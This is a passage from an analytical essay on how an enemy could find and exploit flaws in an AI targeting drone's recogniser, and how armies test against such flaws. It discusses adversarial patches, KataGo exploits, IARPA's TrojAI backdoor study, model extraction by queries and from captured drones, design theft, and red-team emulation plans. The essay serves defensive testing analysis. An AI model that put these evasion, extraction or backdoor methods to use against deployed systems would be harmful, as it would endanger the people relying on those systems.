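*APRICOT* was one of the public products of GARD, a programme on deceptive inputs run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. GARD also produced software for testing defences and the training course that supplied the 24 simplified defences for the AI agents. These resources help an army test its models properly, but its enemies can use them too. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Its findings could be more relevant to the drone than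 results from Go or photograph collections.

IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, studied backdoors in its TrojAI programme. The organisers trained many models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams used labelled examples to build detectors, which the organisers scored on models the teams had not seen. The best detectors did well in several rounds. But the organisers chose which kinds of backdoor to plant, so the scores are little evidence that the detectors would catch a backdoor planted by a contractor using the cryptographic methods of Goldwasser and colleagues.

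A DARPA trial shows that an attacker may not need to search much to find an exploit. According to Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), engineers in the Squad X programme spent six days training a robot's detector to spot people while Marines walked around it. The engineers then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight reached it, two by somersaulting for 300 metres, two by hiding under a cardboard box and one by disguising himself as a fir tree.

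The attempts were not independent, since some of the Marines worked together and all of them faced the same detector on the same day. If the attempts had been independent, eight successes out of eight would show with 95% confidence that the Marines' method of inventing tricks worked at least 69% of the time. The account is also an anecdote from a DARPA official, Phil Root, with no published error rates. It is still a good example of how little effort a search for tricks can take. The Marines had seen the robot in training, but they did not need to know anything about its model to guess that it would look for people walking.

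The engineers could presumably have fixed these failures by adding examples of somersaults and boxes to the training data. Judging by KataGo's history, the next group of Marines might then have needed a different trick, and perhaps a longer search to find it.

### How much of this applies to a weapon

Most of these systems were civilian, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other ways Go should favour the defender, because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and KataGo is far better than any human and trained entirely on games against an opponent. The drone's camera can receive far more inputs, and its recogniser is probably not far better than people. However, a weapon might check its camera against radar or a heat sensor, so that a painted pattern alone would not fool it. The civilian results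 are good evidence that a system with a strong test record can still have a serious exploit, but the 97% win rate at Go cannot be used to estimate how often an exploit would defeat the drone.

Researchers may also be more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones, because successes make better papers. This could make systems look weaker than they are. But Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so some defences may look strong only because no outside expert has attacked them. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that published success rates can also be hard to compare if some attackers had more attempts than others.

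A bigger difference is that the Go attackers could play as many games as their computing allowed, and they knew after each one whether they had won. An enemy could get much the same conditions by running a captured drone's model in a laboratory. Without a copy, it would have to develop its attack on another model and hope it also worked on the drone's. Such attacks can transfer poorly, and the Go attackers had win rates of only 6.1% and 3.5% against unfamiliar programs. The enemy could also try patterns on drones in service, but every attempt would risk revealing the exploit.

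The attackers also had a fixed target. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on an early version of KataGo did not carry over well to later ones, and after KataGo was retrained on ring positions, the original attacker won none of 50 games. An army that retrains its drones shortly before a war might therefore disable exploits that an enemy has been saving for years. The enemy could then adapt those exploits. Adapting the KataGo attack took 1,155 processor-days of extra training, or about 12 days on a hundred processors, so the protection might last only until the enemy captured an updated drone.

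Physical attacks often work much less well outdoors than in the laboratory. This matters less to an enemy sending a whole column down the road than to one who needs a particular tank to escape a particular drone. In the earlier example, a pattern that worked 90% of the time raised the drone's overall failure rate to about 45% when the enemy put it on half of its vehicles. If the pattern worked only 30% of the time outdoors, the rate would still be about 15%, far above the army's limit. The enemy can also test its patterns outdoors on its own range before the war and keep only the ones that work.

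## How espionage on designs narrows the attacker's search

In the earlier search formula, the army's testers and the enemy each have a one-in-a-million chance per hour of finding any given flaw. An enemy that has stolen the drone's designs may search much faster. The earlier example had 1,000 flaws, a million hours of testing and 10,000 hours of enemy search. If the enemy's rate rises tenfold, the expected number of unfixed flaws it holds rises from 3.7 to 35. The testers then need about 7.5 million hours, instead of 5.3 million, to reduce the enemy's chance of holding any unfixed flaw to 5%.

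In principle, more testing can offset the theft. Testing shrinks the enemy's stock of working exploits exponentially, so if the enemy finds flaws ten times faster, the testers need at most about 2.3 million extra hours. Even if the enemy had a complete list of the drone's original flaws, 9.9 million hours of testing would leave only a 5% chance that any of them still worked. But the army may not know about the theft. If it stopped at 5.3 million hours, believing the risk was 5%, and the enemy was finding flaws ten times faster than it assumed, the actual risk would be nearly 40%.

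The factor of ten is an illustration. The real gain depends on what the enemy steals.

### What each kind of material gives

An enemy with a copy of the model's parameters, or weights, has white-box access. They can calculate the gradient for all 150,528 colour values of a standard picture with a few times the computation needed to label the picture once. An enemy who sees only the model's scores would have to estimate that gradient by changing one value at a time, which takes 150,528 extra queries. Practical black-box attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries because they work with much less information than the full gradient.

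An enemy who obtains a model's training data can tell what the model was and wasn't trained on. If the data includes no photographs of tanks under netting in snow, the enemy knows to try that first. The enemy can also use the data to train a similar model. The National Academies warn that an adversary who has seen the training and test data, even without altering it, may discover manipulations that make a system fail in use although it passed developmental and operational testing.

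Source code shows what the drone does with the model's answers. An enemy might learn how confident the model must be before the drone attacks, or that the drone lands whenever its position becomes uncertain, in which case a jammer would be enough to force it down. The code also reveals which publicly available software the drone contains. According to the National Academies, an adversary may already know of unpublished vulnerabilities in such software, so it could use stolen code to find out which of its existing exploits would work against the drone.

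Sensor specifications help an enemy design physical attacks. If each pixel of the drone's camera covers 10 centimetres of a vehicle at the usual distance, finer patterns will blur into a single colour, so the enemy should paint larger blocks. A specification would also reveal that the camera detects infrared light. Such documents get stolen. The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer, Chenguang Gong, who copied more than 3,600 files from his employer in 2023. Some were blueprints for sensors that help military aircraft detect and jam heat-seeking missiles. Prosecutors described a long pattern of theft to benefit China's military, but he admitted stealing trade secrets, not passing them to China.

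An enemy that steals a sufficiently detailed test report can ignore every flaw the testers have already fixed. After a million hours of testing, 368 of the 1,000 flaws remain, so concentrating on them would make the enemy's search 2.7 times as fast. Its expected stock of exploits would rise from 3.7 to 9.9, about what it would have held if the army had never tested the drone. After 5.3 million hours only five flaws remain, but an enemy with such a report would find four of them on average. No real report would be that good a guide, but the calculation shows that a report becomes more useful to a thief as the testing behind it becomes more thorough. Armies therefore have a security reason to keep test reports out of public view.

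A captured drone gives the enemy the camera, the model and the rest of the system in working order. It can also reveal information that the enemy did not steal. The National Academies describe inversion attacks, in which someone with limited access to a model reconstructs some of its training data from its responses. They add that a model trained too heavily on adversarial examples may reveal which attacks its developers prepared it for. A captured drone could therefore supply part of what was in the test report.

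### Searching faster and rehearsing

Documents mostly help an enemy find an exploit sooner. A working copy also lets it check that the exploit works and practise using it. Suppose stolen training data suggests ten paint patterns, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the drone. Without a copy, the enemy has to pick one for its tanks and accept a 10% chance that it works. If it can test all ten on a copy first, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works.

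An enemy that can't read a drone's parameters may be able to copy the model through its outputs. If a very simple model's score is a weighted sum of $d$ measurements plus a constant, $d+1$ queries are enough to copy it exactly. A query with every measurement set to zero gives the constant. For each measurement, a query with that measurement set to 1 and the others set to zero gives its weight after subtracting the constant. A network with millions of parameters is much harder to reproduce, so the enemy would instead show the drone many pictures, record the labels and train a substitute to give the same ones. The substitute is useful if it shares a weakness with the original, even if it differs in many other ways.

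The National Academies expect the Air Force to rely on cyber defences to keep adversaries from its data and to limit queries to its models. Those defences may work for a model on the Air Force's own network, but an enemy that gets hold of a drone can query its onboard model without limit.

The experiments on Go programs suggest how much this access helps. The ring attacker's win rate against the transformer-based program rose from 2.5% to 78% once it could train against that program, even though the program was by then examining 128 times as many positions before each move. The attacker still couldn't read the program's parameters, so the improvement came from playing the target and seeing the result.

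Image attacks also carry over unevenly between models, as the *APRICOT* patches did. A substitute is therefore useful for finding possible attacks, but an enemy would want to test them on a real drone.

### Soviet radars and aircraft

Adolf Tolkachev, a radar designer at a Moscow research institute, spied for the CIA until his arrest in 1985. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a retired CIA officer's history based on the agency's files, describes hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes containing formulas, diagrams and specifications for aircraft radars and weapons-aiming systems. Tolkachev also passed on results from performance tests and from tests of how well fighter radars resisted jamming. The jamming data is close to what an enemy would get by stealing a red team's report on the drone. The CIA received complete documentation for some systems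 before they were fully operational, so American engineers could begin studying them during development.

The documents led the US Air Force to reverse direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its latest fighters. Military officials at a seminar in 1979 said the material had saved them up to five years of research and development, and a US task force went on using it until about 1990. Royden also suggests that the material could have decided a war between the two countries. That is an inference, because the war never happened, and the praise comes from the agency that ran the operation and the officials who received the material. Still, for more than six years the Soviet Union developed and tested radars while its main adversary read its documents.

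The United States also obtained Soviet aircraft. An Iraqi pilot defected to Israel in a MiG-21 fighter in 1966, and Israel lent the aircraft to the US Air Force from January to April 1968, according to Richelson (2013). American pilots flew it in Nevada to find its limits, test their existing tactics against it and develop new ones. In 1969 they did the same with two MiG-17s, flying one 172 times in 55 days and the other 52 times in 20 days. A project using Soviet radars, some real and some replicas, began at the same site in 1970.

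Those flights were mainly a search for weaknesses. Large-scale rehearsal began when a secret squadron flew MiGs against American crews. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG* reports more than 15,000 flights in ten years and almost 6,000 aircrew trained. A crew's first encounter was partly meant to remove the shock of seeing a MiG up close. Later encounters were mock dogfights in which the MiG pilots used Soviet tactics. Tank crews could practise similarly against a captured drone, learning how close it has to be before it reacts and what to do if the paint doesn't work.

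In the 1991 Gulf War, US Air Force pilots destroyed 40 Iraqi fighters, including 12 MiG-21s and MiG-23s, without losing any of their own aircraft to enemy aircraft. The museum notes that many people credit the MiG training as a factor. The tally can't show how much that training contributed, because the American pilots also had other training and newer aircraft. Better evidence may exist in secret files. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018) explains that little has been written about this kind of work, largely because governments have declassified few records of it.

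### The F-35

There is much less evidence that stolen data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, was used. The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015) reports on US intelligence slides that list radar designs, including the number and types of modules, and engine schematics. The stolen material also included maps of how the aircraft's rear deck heats up, which might interest a designer of heat-seeking missiles. The slides give a total of 50 terabytes stolen, which covers many weapons programmes. China called the allegations groundless. The F-35 programme office responded that the slides showed only unclassified data, according to The Washington Times (2015).

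The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* describes how Su Bin, a businessman in the aviation industry, helped hackers choose what to steal. They sent him lists of the files they could reach, and he told them which to take. He also translated some of the contents into Chinese and helped write reports for the Chinese military's general staff on the files' value. CBS News' *Chinese businessman sentenced in U.S. hacking case* names the F-35 among the group's targets. An expert like Su makes a theft much more useful, because terabytes of unsorted files may do little to narrow an attacker's search.

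How the Chinese military used the F-35 data can only be inferred. Observers have long argued that two Chinese stealth fighters borrow from the F-35's design. At a US Senate hearing in June 2013, a senator asked whether the loss of unclassified design data made the F-35 more vulnerable. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, answered that it mainly saved adversaries time and money on their own aircraft and was "not as much a specific vulnerability". His answer is a good reason not to assume that every stolen design becomes an exploit. But Kendall was speaking in public about unclassified data, and an official who knew of a specific vulnerability would probably not have described it there. Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013) reported that he was also "not at all confident" that the unclassified data was well protected.

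Small suppliers can be the easiest place to steal design data. *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017) reports that in 2016 hackers broke into an Australian engineering firm with 50 employees and took about 30 gigabytes of restricted data, some of it about the F-35. They had access for about four months before anyone noticed. The National Law Review reports that they exploited software that nobody had updated for a year, and that they could also have logged in with "admin" as both username and password. The Australian government described the data as commercially sensitive but not classified. An army could guard its drone's model closely and still lose the camera's specifications through a firm like this one.

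### Captured drones in Ukraine

In a war, an enemy can collect weapons from the ground. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes researchers in Kyiv who take apart the wreckage of Russian drones. One of their latest finds was a device that measures the Earth's magnetic field for navigation. *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* (Матюшенко) describes a hidden workshop where Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialists study the drones' construction, software and radio frequencies almost without a break.

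One of the drones they have examined, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself, much as the army's does. Ukrainian military intelligence found that it carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia processor module, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The investigators can be sure of the parts because they have them, but they are partly guessing at how the drone navigates. It has only one satellite-navigation module, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) mentions a downward-pointing laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive with stored imagery. From these, the investigators inferred that the drone compares the ground below with its stored pictures.

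A model's parameters are hard to protect inside a drone that an enemy may capture. The army can encrypt them, but the drone has to decrypt them to fly, so it must carry the key for at least part of the mission. Some armies don't even encrypt them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an Nvidia module from the wreckage of an AI-equipped drone. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted and readable.

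Readable software could give Ukraine something close to white-box access if the model's parameters survived with it. The public does not know whether anyone has used it to develop a way of fooling the drone. If Ukraine had such an exploit, it would have strong reason to keep it secret from Russia, and Russian testers would see no sign of it in their results.

### The attacker has to test too

The army can't tell from its test flights whether an exploit exists, but an enemy that plans to rely on one has a testing problem too. It can't try its painted tanks against the army's drones in battle before the war begins. Its test range may have different light and weather from the road where the battle will take place. The army may also have retrained the model since the enemy last saw it, or quietly replaced it, and the enemy can't tell from its own trials. This is probably the best reason to doubt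 that secret exploits will work as well as their owners hope.

A stolen copy removes much of the difficulty, partly because the enemy's standard is much lower. The army needs 299 passes in a row to support its 1% limit. The enemy might be satisfied with a pattern that works 30% of the time, and three successes in a row would show this with 95% confidence if the trials are independent. The enemy also decides which vehicles to paint and how, so it can test exactly the same vehicles and paint that it will use in war. It still has to assume that its copy is the right version of the drone.

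Stolen material may also be false. The KGB, the Soviet security service, sent fake volunteers to trap CIA officers, and fear of them led the CIA to turn Tolkachev away repeatedly. He first approached an American in January 1977, but the CIA didn't hold a planned meeting with him until January 1979. An army could likewise leave a false model where spies will find it. But a thief can check stolen material against other evidence. Tolkachev's material agreed fully with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications, and an enemy with one captured drone could quickly check whether a stolen model gives the same labels as the drone.

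Changing the model is a stronger defence, as KataGo's retraining showed, but it works only until the attacker adapts. Suppose an enemy needs 30 days to capture an updated drone and another 12, as in the KataGo example, to adapt its exploit. If the army replaces the model every 90 days, the exploit works for the last 48 days of each cycle, or 53% of the time. If the army replaces the model every 30 days, it retires each version before the enemy can adapt the exploit.

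That calculation understates the danger to the army in two ways. Some exploits will survive retraining unchanged, particularly if the new model learns from the same photographs. And an enemy that starts the war can wait until it has adapted its exploit, then attack before the next update, which raises the 53% to 100%.

The army could respond by holding a model back. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which presumably means models that a military keeps out of routine service and loads only when fighting begins. An enemy could not capture such a model from a peacetime patrol, but it could still steal one from the developer's computers. It could also start adapting as soon as the first drone carrying the model came down on its side.

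Every new model also needs new tests, because clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. At 299 trials per version, monthly replacement would require about 3,600 trials a year, and red teams would have only weeks to study each version. A rushed army might field a model with a new weakness. Frequent changes shorten the life of a stolen exploit but leave the army with less evidence about each model.

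Retraining doesn't replace the camera, the radio or the airframe either. In 1980 the CIA judged that Tolkachev's information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviet Union discovered his spying, because new radars would take that long to design, test and deploy. Changes to smaller systems can come faster. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the drones now navigate by matching the ground to stored images, which makes them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams. But Russia knew about the jamming because Ukraine was using it every day, and an army has no such prompt to replace a camera whose specifications an enemy has stolen but never used.

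## How threat-representative testing and adversary emulation work

An army may learn through spying something about how the enemy plans to defeat its drone. Its testers can then try that method on the drone before a war. They copy the enemy's equipment and tactics in threat-representative testing, and a particular unit's habits in adversary emulation.

The American system for threat-representative testing is the best documented. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, runs a unit called TETRA with the Defense Intelligence Agency. TETRA has linked testers with intelligence analysts since 2000, and in fiscal 2025 it managed 130 analysis projects, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*.

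### From a satellite picture to a test range

Suppose satellite pictures show that the enemy has started covering some tanks with canvas frames shaped like the back of a truck. The army wants to know whether its drone would label these tanks as trucks.

The army has pictures of the frames only because the enemy drove the tanks outdoors while a satellite was overhead. If the enemy had kept the frames in a shed, the army would know nothing about them. A real frame would be more useful than a picture. TETRA gives the intelligence services a ranked list of the foreign equipment that testers need. Testers can use captured or purchased equipment directly, or engineers can take it apart and copy it. DOT&E reports that TETRA worked on dozens of acquisitions in fiscal 2025. But putting a frame on the list doesn't make one available. The intelligence services still need an opportunity to get it, such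 as an Iraqi pilot's defection in a MiG-21.

Analysts can measure the frame's shape from the pictures, but they may not know how warm it gets, how many the enemy owns or what it is for. If they decide that it hides tanks from satellites and that crews remove it before battle, the testers will probably leave it out of the test. For American weapons, analysts record such judgements in a classified document called a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. TETRA reviewed the report for the missile defence system in fiscal 2025 and identified emerging threats for it to cover. A report that nobody has reviewed recently could omit the frame.

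Engineers turn the assessment into a threat model, a description detailed enough to use in a test. A model of the frame would include the frame's dimensions and colours and how the canvas warms in the sun. A model of a jammer would include its power, its frequencies and how the jammer reacts to a change in the drone's signal. Engineers have to estimate whatever nobody has measured, and later users of the model may not realise which numbers are guesses. Rival powers also develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025.

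Engineers use the model to build a surrogate, a physical or digital copy of the threat. In fiscal 2025, TETRA finished 10 models of radio-frequency threats and 10 of infrared or optical ones, along with more than 50 that react to what the tested system does. Such reactions can matter a great deal. An earlier edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* explains that most American radar emulators reproduced a foreign radar's signals but left out the processing behind them, including the logic that protects the radar from jamming. An American jammer that did well against the emulator might therefore do badly against the actual radar.

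Officials also have to decide whether a surrogate is good enough. Validation compares it with the real threat, and accreditation is the formal decision to accept it for a particular use. A copy of the frame might be accurate to the centimetre but look wrong in infrared because its canvas came from a different factory. It could then be accredited for testing a daylight camera, but that would be no reason to trust it in tests of an infrared one. Validation is also weakest for the threats the army knows least about. If nobody in the army has ever held a real frame, the testers can only compare their copy with the satellite pictures they used to build it.

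The range also limits what can be tested. The Navy usually sets its practice torpedoes to pass safely above or below the target submarine, so those tests don't cover the final approach. Aviation rules sometimes restrict how often American ranges can jam or imitate satellite navigation signals, which the drone relies on. DOT&E also cites security as a reason to move some tests indoors or into simulation. A foreign satellite might photograph the copied frame on the range, which would show the enemy that the army knew about it.

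Suppose it takes six months to get the pictures, four to assess them, eight to produce the model, six to build the copy, two to accredit it and four to get time on the range. The drone is then tested against the copy 30 months after the enemy built the original frame. If the enemy redesigns the frame once a year, the copy is two or three designs old. If each of the six steps also has an independent 90% chance of preserving the detail that fools the drone, that detail reaches the test only 53% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why DOT&E wants emulators that testers can reprogram quickly.

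### Known threats with no surrogate

Intelligence agencies can know about a threat for years without testers having anything that behaves like it. DOT&E publishes a list of these gaps. In fiscal 2025 the Navy needed a mobile target to represent a diesel-electric submarine, and its supersonic target drone could not fly the evasive manoeuvres of the missiles it was meant to imitate. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models, validated by the intelligence agencies, for their operational tests.

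In the earlier edition, DOT&E wrote more bluntly that the Navy was testing torpedoes against American countermeasures that work differently from foreign ones. The Navy also had no models of the foreign radars used to find ships before launching anti-ship missiles, so DOT&E could not assess how well American systems would perform against those radars.

TETRA's database lists about 3,380 threats but only a little over 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment. Some of these may represent several threats, but if most represent just one, over a thousand threats have nothing to represent them.

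For the drone, the most relevant item on the list is a shortage of realistic mock enemy vehicles. DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable shells that look like an adversary's vehicles, with the right coatings, camouflage and decoys. An army without them might test its drone on its own tanks. It would then have accurate results for vehicles the drone should never attack, but would partly be guessing how the drone performs against the enemy's tanks.

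The list is also a request for money, so DOT&E has a reason to emphasise the gaps. Some of them are closing. In fiscal 2025, for example, the Missile Defense Agency flew a hypersonic target in a flight mission for the first time. But TETRA, which leads boards of intelligence, testing and industry experts that review radio-frequency and infrared threats, was still developing the first version of a similar board for AI.

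AI in the enemy's equipment also makes that equipment harder to copy for testing. TETRA examined 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare in fiscal 2025, partly to help develop models of threats that adapt. If an enemy jammer learns during a fight, a copy has to learn in much the same way. Two jammers with the same hardware could behave differently after a week of learning from different signals, and testers would have access only to their own.

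### What the rules require

The December 2024 text of the Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires testers to attack the systems during live fire testing, which examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack. Those tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation means questioning a system to get information from it.

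These rules would cover the drone's recogniser, because it learned from labelled photographs. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as KataGo did. If the drone had learned its flying tactics by trial and error, the manual wouldn't cover those tactics. The Pentagon says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature.

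The required attacks are also open to interpretation. The glossary has no entry for "counter-AI techniques", and it defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data. That is an ordinary use of AI, whereas security researchers normally use the word for stealing a model or its training data. The manual sets no minimum for the attackers' skill or time, and leaves such details to test plans and companion manuals. Testing for evasion could therefore mean a day with a few well-known adversarial stickers or six months of adaptive attack.

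The manual is stronger on access. It says test organisations should help shape contracts so that they can obtain the training data and trained parameters. An army can then give its red team white-box access and doesn't have to assume that the enemy will never get it.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the drone because the drone selects and attacks targets without further human action. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" against adaptive adversaries' realistic countermeasures but gives no number for it, so officials can meet the requirement with a judgement rather than a bound. They also can't judge whether a countermeasure is realistic until somebody has thought of it.

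The same difficulty affects the directive's rule on new approvals. Senior officials must review a modified weapon again if the countermeasures expected from an adversary differ substantially from those the weapon was approved against. Satellite pictures of the canvas frame might lead to such a review, but an undisclosed exploit can't, because nobody on the army's side expects it.

Other parts of the directive are more useful against surprises. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software using new data. Before fielding, officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later, and that someone will monitor for changes in the weapon's environment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, including these checks, when the military need is urgent.

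This wording dates from January 2023, so anyone applying the directive should check the latest text. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes President Trump's June 2026 order for a rewrite. The order set a deadline of 3 September, and CSIS notes that it also calls for a review every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new rules shortened testing or sped up fielding. Yearly reviews could keep the list of expected countermeasures more current, but shorter testing would leave less time to find unexpected ones.

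Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, focuses more on who is responsible for the risks. Defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams manage risks throughout a system's life. That makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked the drone. The American manual is more specific about which kinds of attack a test should include. Under either set of rules, a team can plan only for attacks that someone has identified.

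### Copying a particular opponent

Adversary emulation usually starts from a catalogue of what attackers have done before. The best known, ATT&CK, is public and draws on real intrusions. It is run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. ATT&CK sorts techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and links each technique to the groups that have used it. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, but it also includes researchers' demonstrations, so it goes somewhat beyond what attackers have been caught doing.

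ATT&CK lists techniques that somebody noticed and reported, so it is biased towards attackers who were careless, unlucky or very active. It also doesn't show how likely attackers are to use each technique, since a common technique that defenders rarely detect may have few reports.

Suppose the army's intelligence service has tracked an enemy hacking unit across three break-ins at defence suppliers. The unit sends engineers fake job offers with infected attachments, then uses the engineers' passwords to copy design files. Analysts also know that the enemy's ground troops paint panels on their vehicles and jam satellite navigation. The testers could write the following plan.

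| Stage | What intelligence has seen | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Fake job offers to engineers | Send harmless copies to staff at the drone's supplier | How many people open them, and how soon anyone reports one |
| Moving around | Use of stolen passwords | Log in as a maintenance worker and try to reach the laptop that updates the drones | Whether anyone notices the login |
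| Theft | Copying of design files | Copy the recogniser from the laptop | How long the theft goes unnoticed |
| Preparation | Tests of painted panels on a range | Try the known panel designs on the copied model | Which designs fool it |
| Attack | Painted tanks supported by jamming | Drive painted and plain tanks past drones flown by ordinary crews | Wrong labels, the crews' reactions and the time to recover |

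The testers keep to methods the enemy is known to use. If they notice that the laptop also accepts "admin" as a password, they report it but don't log in that way, because the unit has never done so. This restraint lets the army run the same plan next year, or on a different drone, and compare the results.

Suppose the painted panels fool the drone in 24 of 40 passes, and in none of 40 after the engineers retrain the recogniser. If the passes are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the retrained drone fails on fewer than 7.2% of passes with those panels. That bound is useful if the enemy uses those panels.

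The exercise also tests the crews. Say ten crews each face the painted tanks once, and seven notice that something is wrong and take manual control. The testers can be 95% confident that at least 39% of similar crews would do the same. They need a new crew for every run, because a crew that has seen the trick will look for it.

In the United States, TETRA supplies current intelligence on cyber threats for tests of the Patriot air defence system's command network, so that the tests mirror adversaries' methods.

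A red team can instead be free to choose its own methods. The army might ask it to get a tank down the road without the drone attacking it. The team could use the painted panels, but it might also notice that the drone returns to recharge every 40 minutes and send the tank through then, an approach the testers would not have found in any catalogue of attacks on AI. However, results depend heavily on who is in the team and are hard to compare from year to year. Good red teams are also scarce, and DOT&E wants the Pentagon's to have more trained staff and more expertise in using AI for attack and defence.

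### What each method can establish

A single successful attack, such as a painted tank getting past a drone on the test range, proves that an exploit exists without any need for statistics. When an attack fails, the result applies only to the testers' version of it, and an adversary's version might still work.

Threat-representative tests are therefore the right way to find out whether a known attack works, how often it works and whether a repair stops it. Emulation can also show whether crews notice an attack and how fast they recover. A red team can find exploits that neither intelligence nor the catalogues contain. But none of these tests can deliberately copy an enemy method that intelligence has never seen. A red team might invent the same method, but the army has no way to know how likely that is.

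Against unknown attacks, the most useful result of testing is what the army learns about recovery. Suppose testers secretly give some drones a recogniser with an unfamiliar flaw, and the army takes three days to realise what is wrong, six more to retrain the model and another four to update every drone. An enemy exploit about as hard to notice and repair would work for about 13 days. The retraining and update times should apply to many kinds of exploit, including ones nobody has seen.

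The three days are much less dependable. Drones that crash get attention quickly, but a drone that labels a tank "bus" and flies on gives its crew no sign of trouble, and the army may find out only when the tanks reach their objective. By then the enemy may already have gotten what it needed from the exploit, and a quick repair would only protect the army in the next battle.

### Do new attacks resemble old ones?

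Many new attacks are variations on old ones. A drone that resists every known sticker attack, for example, might also resist a sticker that an enemy has kept secret. If resistance generally carried over in this way, tests against known attacks would reveal a lot about undisclosed exploits.

A defence can stop a whole class of attacks, including unknown ones, when every attack in the class depends on the same step and the defence blocks that step. The length check on a drone's radio, for example, stops every message that is too long for its memory space, including those that nobody has written yet. Similarly, a drone that compares its satellite position with its own motion sensors can catch any false signal that suddenly moves its position by a kilometre, whoever built the transmitter. It might miss a false signal that shifts the position by a metre at a time, because the comparison might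 never detect a sudden jump.

Similar appearance is a much weaker reason to expect a defence against one attack to stop another. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original ring attacker, but not retrained ones or the two-stone attack. Stickers, netting and canvas frames may all make the drone mislabel a tank, but that alone is no reason to expect a defence against one to work against the others.

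To measure how far a defence generalises, testers have to withhold whole types of attack from the developers. The American manual requires independent test data that includes some examples unlike those in training, but a photograph of a familiar sticker in unfamiliar weather would meet that rule without testing a new type of attack.

Testers might list 30 types of attack, choose 10 at random, and give the developers only the other 20. A separate team would prepare the 10 and keep even their names secret. The selection would be random because testers might otherwise hold back the types that are easiest to stage. The testers would then try all 30 on the finished model.

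It helps to keep several kinds of attack out of training, some more unfamiliar than others, because an overall failure rate would hide how much protection varies between them. In an invented example, the drone mislabels 2% of tanks with new examples of stickers it trained on, 9% with a new kind of sticker, and 40% with attacks that work on another principle, such as changing how a tank looks in infrared. The training would then protect well against familiar kinds of sticker, fairly well against the new kind, and badly against the other attacks.

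Testers can also split the attacks by date. The developers use only attacks that were public by the end of 2024, and the testers try the ones that appeared in 2025 and 2026. This comes closer to the army's real problem, because the later attacks are ones that people went on to invent. The test still leaves out any attacks that their inventors kept secret.

The number of attack types limits what such a test can prove. Suppose the drone resists all 10 held-back types in 100 trials each. Despite the 1,000 trials, the testers have sampled only 10 types, so they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of types would defeat the drone. To reduce that figure to 5%, they would need 59 types. For 1% they would need 299, and they might struggle to think of that many distinct types.

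Even a 5% chance that each new type defeats the drone would be too high if the enemy keeps trying, because an enemy that independently tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding one that works. The calculation also assumes that the enemy's ideas come from the same pool as the testers', but the enemy may use a principle that the testers never considered.

Held-back types also lose their value as tests. Once the developers learn that infrared paint defeats the drone and train the model to resist it, infrared paint becomes another known attack. The testers therefore need new types for every round, and they will use up the obvious ones first.

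Bad results are easier to use than good ones. If four of the 10 held-back attack types defeat the drone, training on known attacks has not given it general protection. The army can act on that without knowing what the enemy has found. It could require a human to check every label before an attack, or put soldiers with binoculars on the road so that it doesn't depend on the drone to spot the tanks.

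## What audits and combat show about earlier test results

A bad test result helps an army only if somebody acts on it, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined whether anybody does. It reviewed reports of cybersecurity tests on major weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) reports that testers found flaws that could make a mission fail in nearly every system that reached operational testing in those years.

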